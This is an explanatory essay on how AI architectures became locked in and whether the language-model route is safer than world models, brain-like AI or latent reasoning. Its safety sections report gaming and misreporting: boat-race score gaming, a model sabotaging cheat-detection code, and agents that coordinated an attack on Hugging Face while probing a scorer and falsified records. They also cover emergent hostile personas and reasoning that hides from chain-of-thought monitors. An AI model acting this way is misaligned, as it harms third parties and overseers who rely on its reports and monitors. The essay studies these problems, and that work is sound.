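Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million weights, and compared how much computation each design needed to predict text equally well.

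| Point of comparison | Computation an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| Weaker prediction in the experiments | 7.9 times |
| Better prediction in the experiments | 29 times |
| Computing budgets of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Computing budgets of 2023 (extrapolated, with an older training recipe for the transformer) | 352 times |

The transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the transformer 72 percent, measured logarithmically, of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023. By contrast, undoing several later improvements to the transformer hardly affected how it scaled.

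A laboratory that tried the transformer only on very small models would have seen a much smaller benefit. The same could be true of some rival to the transformer today. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method might even do worse than the standard one at small scale and better at large scale. Researchers may reject such a method because they can't afford a large enough test, much as the government in Cowan's model drops a good reactor after a failed trial.

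The 352-fold figure is less certain than the smaller ones because it comes from extending a trend far beyond the experiments, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The team also used a standard single-layer LSTM and left out later variants. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, so some of the transformers' measured advantage may come from that extra work.

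Newer recurrent designs have narrowed the gap. State-space models and the related DeltaNet design still keep a fixed-size summary, but they update it by simpler rules that a GPU can compute for many tokens in parallel. Hybrid models combine recurrence with attention. According to *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), attention is good at finding a particular item in earlier text, while recurrence is good at tracking something that keeps changing.

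The best like-for-like evidence on hybrids comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which compared transformers, purely recurrent models and hybrids trained on the same data under the same conditions, with 60 to 760 million weights. The hybrids, which had three recurrent layers for every transformer layer, needed less data and less computation than the transformers at every scale. The developers then trained a hybrid with 7 billion weights. The choice of recurrent layer seems to matter less. *Flash PD-SSM* (2026) tried four kinds of recurrent layer, alone or combined, in a hybrid with 3 billion weights, and average test accuracy stayed between 58.1 and 59.7 percent.

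Another rival, the diffusion language model, starts from masked or scrambled text and fills in many positions at once over several passes. An early comparison found that it needed 16 times as much computation as a standard model to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a substantially smaller gap. It also cites a study in which diffusion models eventually overtook standard ones when text was scarce and both trained on the same data repeatedly. Diffusion models could therefore become the better choice if developers run short of new text.

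The transformer therefore beat the LSTM on merit, but the hybrids' results suggest that using attention in every layer was partly an accident of what researchers discovered first. Switching to a hybrid is fairly easy, because it runs on the same chips and trains on the same text. Some developers have already done so. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model, for example, combines DeltaNet layers with attention.

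### Written and latent reasoning

Language models often answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of computations in a row before it produces a token. Each step it writes becomes part of its input, so it can build on that step later.

In latent reasoning, the network carries its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a list of 4,000 internal numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold 64,000 bits. The network may not use all that capacity. An ordinary transformer can also look back at internal records of earlier tokens, so words are not its only memory, but it must still choose one token at each step.

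*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes Coconut, a method that lets a language model reason without putting every step into words. Normally, a model turns the numbers from its last layer into a token and then takes that token as its next input. Coconut feeds the numbers straight back in instead. Hao and colleagues first trained a small model, GPT-2, on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with steps of this kind. The model scored 97 percent on a logic test that required searching through many possible paths, compared with 77.5 percent for written reasoning, but only 34 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 43 percent for written reasoning.

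Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion weights that reasons by reusing some of its layers. Two layers read the input, four form a block that can run repeatedly, and two produce the output. With 32 repetitions, the input passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. The team varied the number of repetitions during training, so users can choose more repetitions for harder problems. Extra repetitions improved results on reasoning tests, up to a point.

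Later in 2025, a team led by ByteDance researchers trained similar models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They reported that models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched ordinary ones with up to 12 billion. But Ouro runs its layers four times, so the larger model does about as much computation per token as an ordinary one with 10 billion weights, and the design mainly saves memory. All these models are small compared with the leading systems, so their results don't show how latent reasoning would perform at that scale.

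Written reasoning had an early advantage over latent reasoning because models could learn it from training on text with little extra work. People have published many worked solutions that a network can imitate, but no similar collection exists for latent reasoning. Training on written solutions is also more efficient, since a transformer can process all the steps at once, whereas Coconut has to compute its latent steps in order.

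Even so, this is probably the most contingent of the four choices. A developer could add latent steps to a language model without giving up its chips, data or products, and results from the small models suggest no basic obstacle. Switching to a hybrid design could also reduce written reasoning unintentionally, since hybrids can solve some problems with less of it than a transformer needs.

### What keeps developers on the present route

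David's conditions for lock-in fit large AI systems fairly well. Chips, software, data and skills have to work together, larger systems spread their costs over more users, and the investment is hard to recover. According to Xataka, technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres because they expect human-level AI.

Hardware makers add to this by designing for methods that are already popular, because they need customers who will still be there in a few years. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says the investment pays off only if the chip is used for more than three years. The capsule network, an unusual image-recognition design, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that chips tuned to transformers could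 hold back text diffusion in the same way. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing software for upcoming chips early to create demand for them.

Chips seem to entrench neural networks in general more than language models in particular. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, rejects the language-model route but will use Nvidia GPUs through Google Cloud. Data and skills are harder to transfer to other approaches. A company that has spent years collecting text and hiring people to grade written answers can't use much of that work to train a robot.

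Competition also discourages companies from leaving the dominant approach. In Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), LeCun says that the leading companies are all pursuing the same approach and that none can risk leaving it, for fear of falling behind. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports a similar complaint from Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left because he thought fundamental research was no longer possible at such a commercial company. Both men now run rival ventures and have reason to say this, but their account fits Arthur's model, in which each adopter does better by following the leader.

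### What the rival programmes have achieved

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to build world models, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. His preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), converts a scene into a summary and predicts how the summary will change, rather than predicting every pixel, so it can ignore details such as fluttering leaves. This makes planning much faster. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a JEPA model needed about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, while a model that generated pixels needed about 4 minutes.

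LeCun and two colleagues have proved that one kind of JEPA can recover the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position and speed. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), the proof requires those variables to follow a bell curve and the training data to cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles from evenly spread data with an R² of about 0.95 (1 would be perfect). When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a serious limitation because robots at work mostly produce goal-directed data.

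*La-JEPA* (2026) reports that its medium-sized model succeeded 95.2 percent of the time on 20 simulated robot tasks in standard scenes, but only 56.5 percent when the conditions varied at random. It beat a rival built on a pretrained language model by 15.3 points in the standard scenes and 19.6 points in the varied ones. Controlling a robot therefore doesn't require starting from text, though neither system is reliable outside familiar conditions.

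Other world models generate video. Inc. Russia reports that the Californian company Odyssey claimed 66.1 points for its Odyssey-3 model on a test of physical realism. The company made eight videos for each task and used a selection method to pick one; without selection, the average over four runs was 63.4. The company also says that robots using the model learned to correct failed grasps after a few dozen hours of demonstrations. In November 2026 a university in Abu Dhabi released PAN 2, which predicts in video the result of an action the user describes in words. According to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026), anyone can download and test it, which should make its developers' claims easier to check.

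The reinforcement-learning ventures are at an earlier stage. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion by April 2026 without an established product, largely because of Silver's work on AlphaZero. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Neural networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, but Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Sutton calling this problem "totally curable". He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

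These ventures show that investors will still fund alternatives, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect if the present route had a serious weakness. But $1 billion is small compared with the investment in language models, and results may take years. AMI Labs was still in its research phase in September 2026 and gave no timetable for a product, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

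### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun told students in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he accepts they are becoming very good at writing code. But he describes them as systems with a huge memory that retrieve answers and don't invent new solutions.

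Test results from that month are hard to reconcile with this description. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best leading model scored 0.5 percent in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard set-up, and 99.9 percent in one with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra also scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, compared with a best score of about 5 percent when that tier launched in July 2025. A system that could only retrieve stored answers would not do this well on unpublished problems and new games.

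LeCun's narrower claim, that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, could still be true, but it no longer applies to the leading systems, which also learn from images and through reinforcement learning. If such a system reached human level, LeCun could credit these additions, while his opponents could reply that the additions worked only because of the pretraining on text.

Neither test requires a body, and ARC-AGI-3's games are far simpler than a kitchen or a building site. LeCun's case is therefore strongest for physical skills and for learning that continues after a system goes into use. World models are still unproven there too, as *La-JEPA*'s results under varied conditions show. A fairer comparison would give a language-based system and a world model the same data and computation, then test both on physical tasks that neither was trained on.

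## Is the language-model route safer than the alternatives?

World models and agents that learn from their own experience attract investors mainly because they might become more capable than language models, but they would also bring different dangers. Any judgment that the language-model route is safe or unsafe must compare it with a specific alternative. The systems compared must also have similar abilities, because a program that can only play Go is harmless however its developers trained it.

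| Alternative | Main difference from today's language models |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | An agent starts without human text and learns only from a score |
| Brain-like AI | A system keeps learning as it acts, guided by built-in rewards that resemble human drives |
| Latent reasoning | A language model carries more of its intermediate steps in internal numbers instead of words |
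| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not act |
| Guaranteed safe AI | A mathematical proof shows that a system stays within set limits |
| Comprehensive AI services | Many specialised systems with limited tasks replace one general agent |

Researchers proposed Scientist AI, guaranteed safe AI and comprehensive AI services in order to reduce danger. Developers pursue the other alternatives mostly for performance.

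### Goals from a score and norms from text

An agent trained by reinforcement learning from scratch learns whatever raises its score. In 2016 OpenAI trained one on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. It scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

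Training an agent to score better doesn't always give it the intended goal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had played well throughout training, so they could not have detected the problem from its score.

A person can ask a language model in plain words to win the race, and its training text covers races well enough for it to connect the request with crossing a finishing line. That text also covers promises, property, privacy and many other things that nobody knows how to write into a scoring rule. Developers then need comparatively little further training to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

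Researchers disagree about how much a language model's knowledge of human values contributes to safety. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions showed that human values are easier to convey to a machine than early writers on AI risk had expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those writers, replied that he had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. A model's behaviour after a change in its training is some evidence in this dispute, but good answers to moral questions can't settle it.

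### Characters that generalise badly

Human text describes villains as well as helpful people, and training can easily bring out the wrong character. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. Yet on a selected set of open questions about other subjects, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

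The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the same flawed code was for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code. OpenAI researchers later found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and they could restore normal behaviour by training on a few hundred good examples. An agent trained only on a boat race has no such persona to bring out, so both this hazard and its easy repair are specific to the language-model route.

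Reinforcement learning can cause the same problem without any deliberately bad examples. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. It then behaved badly in other situations, and in one test it sabotaged code for detecting cheating about 12 percent of the time. The researchers prevented most of this wider bad behavior by stating in the training instructions that cheating on those tasks was acceptable.

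Developers can't look for bad characters by reading a model's weights. Researchers have linked some internal patterns to concepts, but nobody can yet list a large model's aims. This is a reason to want designs that people could prove safe, if such designs worked, but not a reason to prefer game-playing agents or brain-like AI, which would be just as opaque.

Tests of behaviour are the usual substitute, but they are less reliable because language models have read about AI testing. If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent in real use of Codex, OpenAI's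 programming agent.

Broad knowledge also makes misuse easier. AlphaZero can't help anyone break into a computer, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first of the company's models to reach its Critical level of cybersecurity ability. Any system with comparable general ability would need much of the same knowledge, though, so this is mainly an argument for narrow systems.

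### Why a brain-like successor could be harder to align

The researcher Steven Byrnes thinks language models are a poor guide to the dangers ahead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a brain-like design, not language models, will reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of the best humans. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance see a continuous path from language models to superintelligence.

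Byrnes calls a design brain-like if it uses the brain's general method, without necessarily copying its cells. Such a system would learn continually, plan with a model of the world and prefer plans that it expects to bring more reward. The revised version of his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* says that safety depends on the choice of reward function, which is the rule for what counts as rewarding, and that how to choose it is an unsolved problem.

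He argues that a model pretrained to predict what people write also learns to write as they do, and that much of its ordinary decency comes from this imitation. A brain-like system would treat human behaviour as a fact about the world and copy it only when that brought reward. Every reward function that anyone now knows how to write has gaps, and a capable planner would find them, as the boat agent did. *Foom & Doom 2* concludes that without a conceptual breakthrough, such an AI would pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

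People are a partial counterexample, since brains often produce kindness. Byrnes attributes that to inborn social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write as a reward function. Researchers could work out how before anyone builds a brain-like system, or its builders could combine its learning method with pretraining on text. So the argument makes a brain-like successor look more dangerous by default, but it doesn't show that one couldn't be made safe.

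Byrnes's forecast about ability is easier to question. He holds that language models are much worse than their test scores suggest at planning and carrying out long projects on their own. But by the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents were working together for days on projects that OpenAI did not want. If he is still right about ability, the safety of language models offers little protection, because the dangerous system will be something other than a language model.

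Byrnes's argument also applies to language models as their training changes. As more of a model's behaviour comes from rewards for results, less of it comes from imitating people. A language model trained very heavily by reinforcement learning could lose the advantage that he credits to pretraining while keeping everything it has learned about the world.

### What readable reasoning offers

Language models also write out much of their reasoning in words. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read this chain of thought and look for an intention to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this a unique opportunity for safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with contributors from most of the leading AI companies. They expected monitoring to miss some misbehaviour, and warned that developers could easily lose monitorability, which is a monitor's ability to tell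 from the chain of thought what a model is going to do and why.

Readers can learn about a model's reasoning from its written steps partly because, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, the model needs those steps to solve hard enough tasks. On an easy task, the model can find the answer before writing anything, so any steps it writes need not show how it found the answer.

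In 2025, OpenAI researchers tested how well monitors could catch a model that had learned to cheat at programming tasks. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught about 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only the model's actions and results.

A less encouraging result comes from an Anthropic experiment, described in Exame, in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can affect the written reasoning without being named there. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

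Reading a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a simulation in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's rule violations. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible explanations in the reasoning may have made violations look acceptable. OpenAI's account did not give the number of records or explain the result, and monitors in other experiments caught more problems when they could read the reasoning. The reasoning is best treated as evidence to check against the actions.

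### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work inside OpenAI to find out why they did it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which studies what AI systems can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

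OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack grew out of their attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks, but took part anyway. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. So the models could recognise the norm, but most did not act on it. This supports Yudkowsky's side of the argument about understanding and action. Like the boat agent, the agents pursued the score when they could not do the task, so pretraining on human text had not removed that failure.

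The same incident is good evidence that readable reasoning is valuable. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with the raw reasoning of one agent, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent. From these they concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal the answers. They could hardly have learned that from a record of network traffic. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Fortune that reading the reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

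The investigators had more text than people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some passages remained unclear to them. About 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsified entries about the agents' actions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it allowed them to publish only thirty passages of reasoning word for word. They say they noted every omission that matters to their conclusions.

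All of this reading took place after the attack. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. It adds that during research OpenAI relies heavily on isolating models, because it can't yet fully count on their alignment to prevent harm.

### Is the reasoning becoming harder to monitor?

Evidence from early 2026 was reassuring because it showed that models had little control over their reasoning and so would struggle to disguise it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March, tested whether models could follow a rule while reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. OpenAI's newest model succeeded 0.3 percent of the time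 when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The company also found Astra better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks. If the flags depended partly on what the model wrote, some of that drop may have come from Astra revealing less rather than behaving better.

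Later in the year, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes using two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out steps, and how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without written steps, and some architecture changes increased this ability further. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.

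The finding about reinforcement learning differs from the March result, in which more reinforcement learning reduced control by a factor of over ten. The effect may depend on the kind of training. Control is also different from concealment, and Inc. Russia notes that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding monitors.

AISI's measurements point in the same direction as OpenAI's. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the institute found in December that Astra could solve, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model it had tested could solve problems that would take an estimated six minutes. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make models monitorable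 are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour would require long reasoning.

Some of this decline comes from the language-model route itself. If better text prediction lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out, written reasoning would become less necessary even if the developer avoided heavy reinforcement learning and kept the standard transformer.

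Other causes of hidden reasoning are design choices that developers could avoid. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reports that part of Astra's network reuses its layers, much as Ouro does, so some of its reasoning never appears in words. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the model can think for longer before it produces each token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible, and that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several critics worried less about Astra than about competitors who might take the method further.

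The cost of computation also discourages readable reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a small model that wrote out long reasoning sometimes matched a larger one that wrote little. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation, which adds up over millions of requests.

Developers may be able to recover some of the monitorability they lose. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about the answer. The method needs no monitor during training, so it does not teach the model to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, and all three improved. The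 researchers have not yet shown that it would work on a model like Astra.

Written reasoning, even in a weakened form, gives language models an advantage over agents trained from scratch, which don't normally put their reasoning into words. A language model whose reasoning was fully latent would lose that advantage but keep the knowledge it learned from text, including the dangerous parts. A world model that predicts in video would at least let people watch its predictions, though the video wouldn't show why a planner ranks one outcome above another.

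### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed in 2025 to build an AI without goals of its own. Their Scientist AI would have one part that produces theories to explain the available data and another that answers questions by weighing the theories' predictions. A language model learns what people are likely to write, whereas Scientist AI would treat the fact that somebody wrote a statement as evidence and estimate separately whether it is true.

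It could also check an agent's plans. Suppose one theory has a 90 percent chance of being right and puts the risk of harm from an action at 0.1 percent. A second has a 9 percent chance and puts the risk at 2 percent, and a third has a 1 percent chance and puts it at 90 percent. The action looks safe under the leading theory alone, but the weighted average risk is about 1.2 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the action.

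The guardrail depends on the accuracy of those estimates. If the system fails to generate the third theory, it will approve the action. Someone also has to define what counts as harm. Even small risks add up for an agent that acts often. A million approved actions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, would cause about 100 harmful events.

People can still supply goals to a predictor that has none. A user could ask which action is most likely to achieve some aim, take that action and ask again, which would turn a good predictor into the planning part of an agent. Companies that sell agents would also have to accept the cost of a second system that checks the agent.

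Bengio and others tested the mathematics of the guardrail in 2024 on a toy gambling problem in which bad choices cause an "explosion". Such tests can reveal faults in the mathematics, but they provide little evidence about whether a neural network can find the right theories about a hospital or a computer network. The 2025 proposal was a research plan, not a working system, and Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to pursue it.

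### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a stricter standard in 2024, which they called guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification. Nobody has to trust the AI that produced the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

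This approach has worked on small, well-defined problems. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units and took in a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools.

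A large language model has billions of weights and accepts any text, so nobody can verify it in this way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest workarounds, such as having an opaque AI write a simpler control program and verifying that program instead. AI that writes proofs could also save most of the labour.

The world model and the specification are harder to obtain. Engineers can describe the pressure in a chemical tank and set a limit for it, but they have no comparable equations for how a patient will respond to advice or how a society will respond to millions of AI workers. A proof about the wrong model guarantees nothing about the real world. Guaranteed safe AI is therefore a promising design for power grids, aircraft and software, but so far not a replacement for a general assistant.

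### Comprehensive AI services

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single superintelligent agent. Under his proposal, called comprehensive AI services, many systems would each do a limited job and then stop. To develop a drug, for example, one service could propose molecules, another could predict which are poisonous, and people could choose which to test. No service would need long-term goals or control over the whole project.

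Single services of this kind can work at scale. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has made predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and few people worry that it will pursue aims of its own. But developers have not shown that a collection of such services can do most kinds of work as well as a general agent.

The usual objection, which the writer Gwern Branwen made in 2016, is that customers will pay for systems that act without waiting for a person. Branwen also argued that acting helps a system learn. Language models have also weakened Drexler's forecast, because one general model now does jobs he expected separate systems to do.

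The Hugging Face incident also bears on the safety argument. OpenAI had given its agents separate, limited tasks and no permission to cooperate, yet hundreds of them formed a common project. Drexler could answer that they were general-purpose agents, some of them trained to be highly persistent, rather than the narrow services he had in mind. A protein predictor would not have tried to cooperate with other systems. But if developers build each service from the same general language model, which is now often cheapest, limiting the services' tasks may not be enough to stop them from cooperating.

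## Can the form of advanced AI still be steered?

Safer designs help only if developers adopt them, and two design choices still seem open. Developers can keep a model's reasoning in readable words or let it move into the network's internal numbers. They can also build systems that only answer and predict, or agents that act on their own. Steering a technology has tended to work when people had a close substitute, the hazard came from the technology's form, people knew about the hazard early, inspectors could tell the variants apart, and the main actors moved together. Readable reasoning meets most of these conditions for now, while systems that only answer and predict meet far fewer.

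### What readable reasoning costs

The leading developers already sell models that reason in words, so these are a close substitute for models that reason latently. Even GPT-6 Astra, which reuses some of its layers, needs written steps for hard problems.

Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning readable. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, applies it to what a developer loses by not training the chain of thought directly. When the researchers included a monitor's verdict in the training reward, a little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents. With too much, the agents still cheated but hid their intention. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also uses the term for the extra computation a small model needs to match a larger one by reasoning for longer.

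Neither figure shows how much would be lost by forgoing latent reasoning at the scale of the leading models. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post about a policy report, asks researchers to find out how much latent reasoning would improve efficiency, because the answer determines which policies are feasible.

Suppose readable reasoning costs a developer 5 percent of its revenue but saves it 3 percent, because its engineers find faults sooner. A developer acting alone would gain 2 percent by giving it up, even if everyone else lost far more. Keeping reasoning readable would then require an agreement or a rule. But if better methods cut the cost to 2 percent, developers would keep it readable out of self-interest. The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar tested might help, since it also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

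Researchers dispute how much of the hazard comes from latent reasoning. OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability mainly to its greater ability rather than its architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a September 2026 essay, argues that ability probably doesn't explain all of it, because the decline was much larger than earlier trends suggested. If OpenAI is right, a ban on latent reasoning would slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

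Developers were warned early enough to act. In July 2025, more than a year before the reports about Astra's architecture, Korbak and colleagues asked them to consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability. After those reports, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of computation in the company's models was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means roughly how many steps a network performs in a row before it produces a token.

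### Could an outsider check?

An inspector with a model's code could work out its depth, so a limit on depth would be about as easy to check as the 20 percent limit on uranium enrichment in research reactors. But depth is only a rough guide to danger, because two models of equal depth can differ greatly in how much they can do without writing out intermediate steps.

Tests of monitorability measure the danger more directly. In April 2026, OpenAI released data and code for many of its tests so that other developers could report comparable results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that companies publish four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps them detect it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

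Outsiders would find it harder to check training methods. Developers often use an automated grader, itself a language model, to score a model's work during reinforcement learning. If the grader sees the chain of thought, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI tries to avoid this, but it disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning of some recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the company's analysis, which presented evidence that the mistake had not made the models harder to monitor. According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, Anthropic made a similar mistake. Both companies made these mistakes even though they could inspect their own training, so an outsider who saw only the finished models would have had little chance of noticing.

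OpenAI has begun to give some outsiders better access. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they can see model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code and training data where their work requires it. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company examining whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

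An inspector of training methods would need this kind of access. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the omissions affect its conclusions. Zvi argues that the arrangement still falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### What developers and governments have agreed

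The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". The forum is an association of leading AI companies, so the recommendation is the closest thing to a shared norm on a training method. The qualifier "all else equal" lets each company decide when other considerations outweigh the recommendation.

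OpenAI also promised, when it released Astra, not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not name the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell when it has broken the promise.

Laws and official codes mostly deal with how companies assess and disclose risk. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European code mentions mathematical safety guarantees and transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as examples of measures a company might use, but requires neither. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, saying developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement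 learning on a leading model. A government could use such documents to ask about architecture and graders without prescribing a design.

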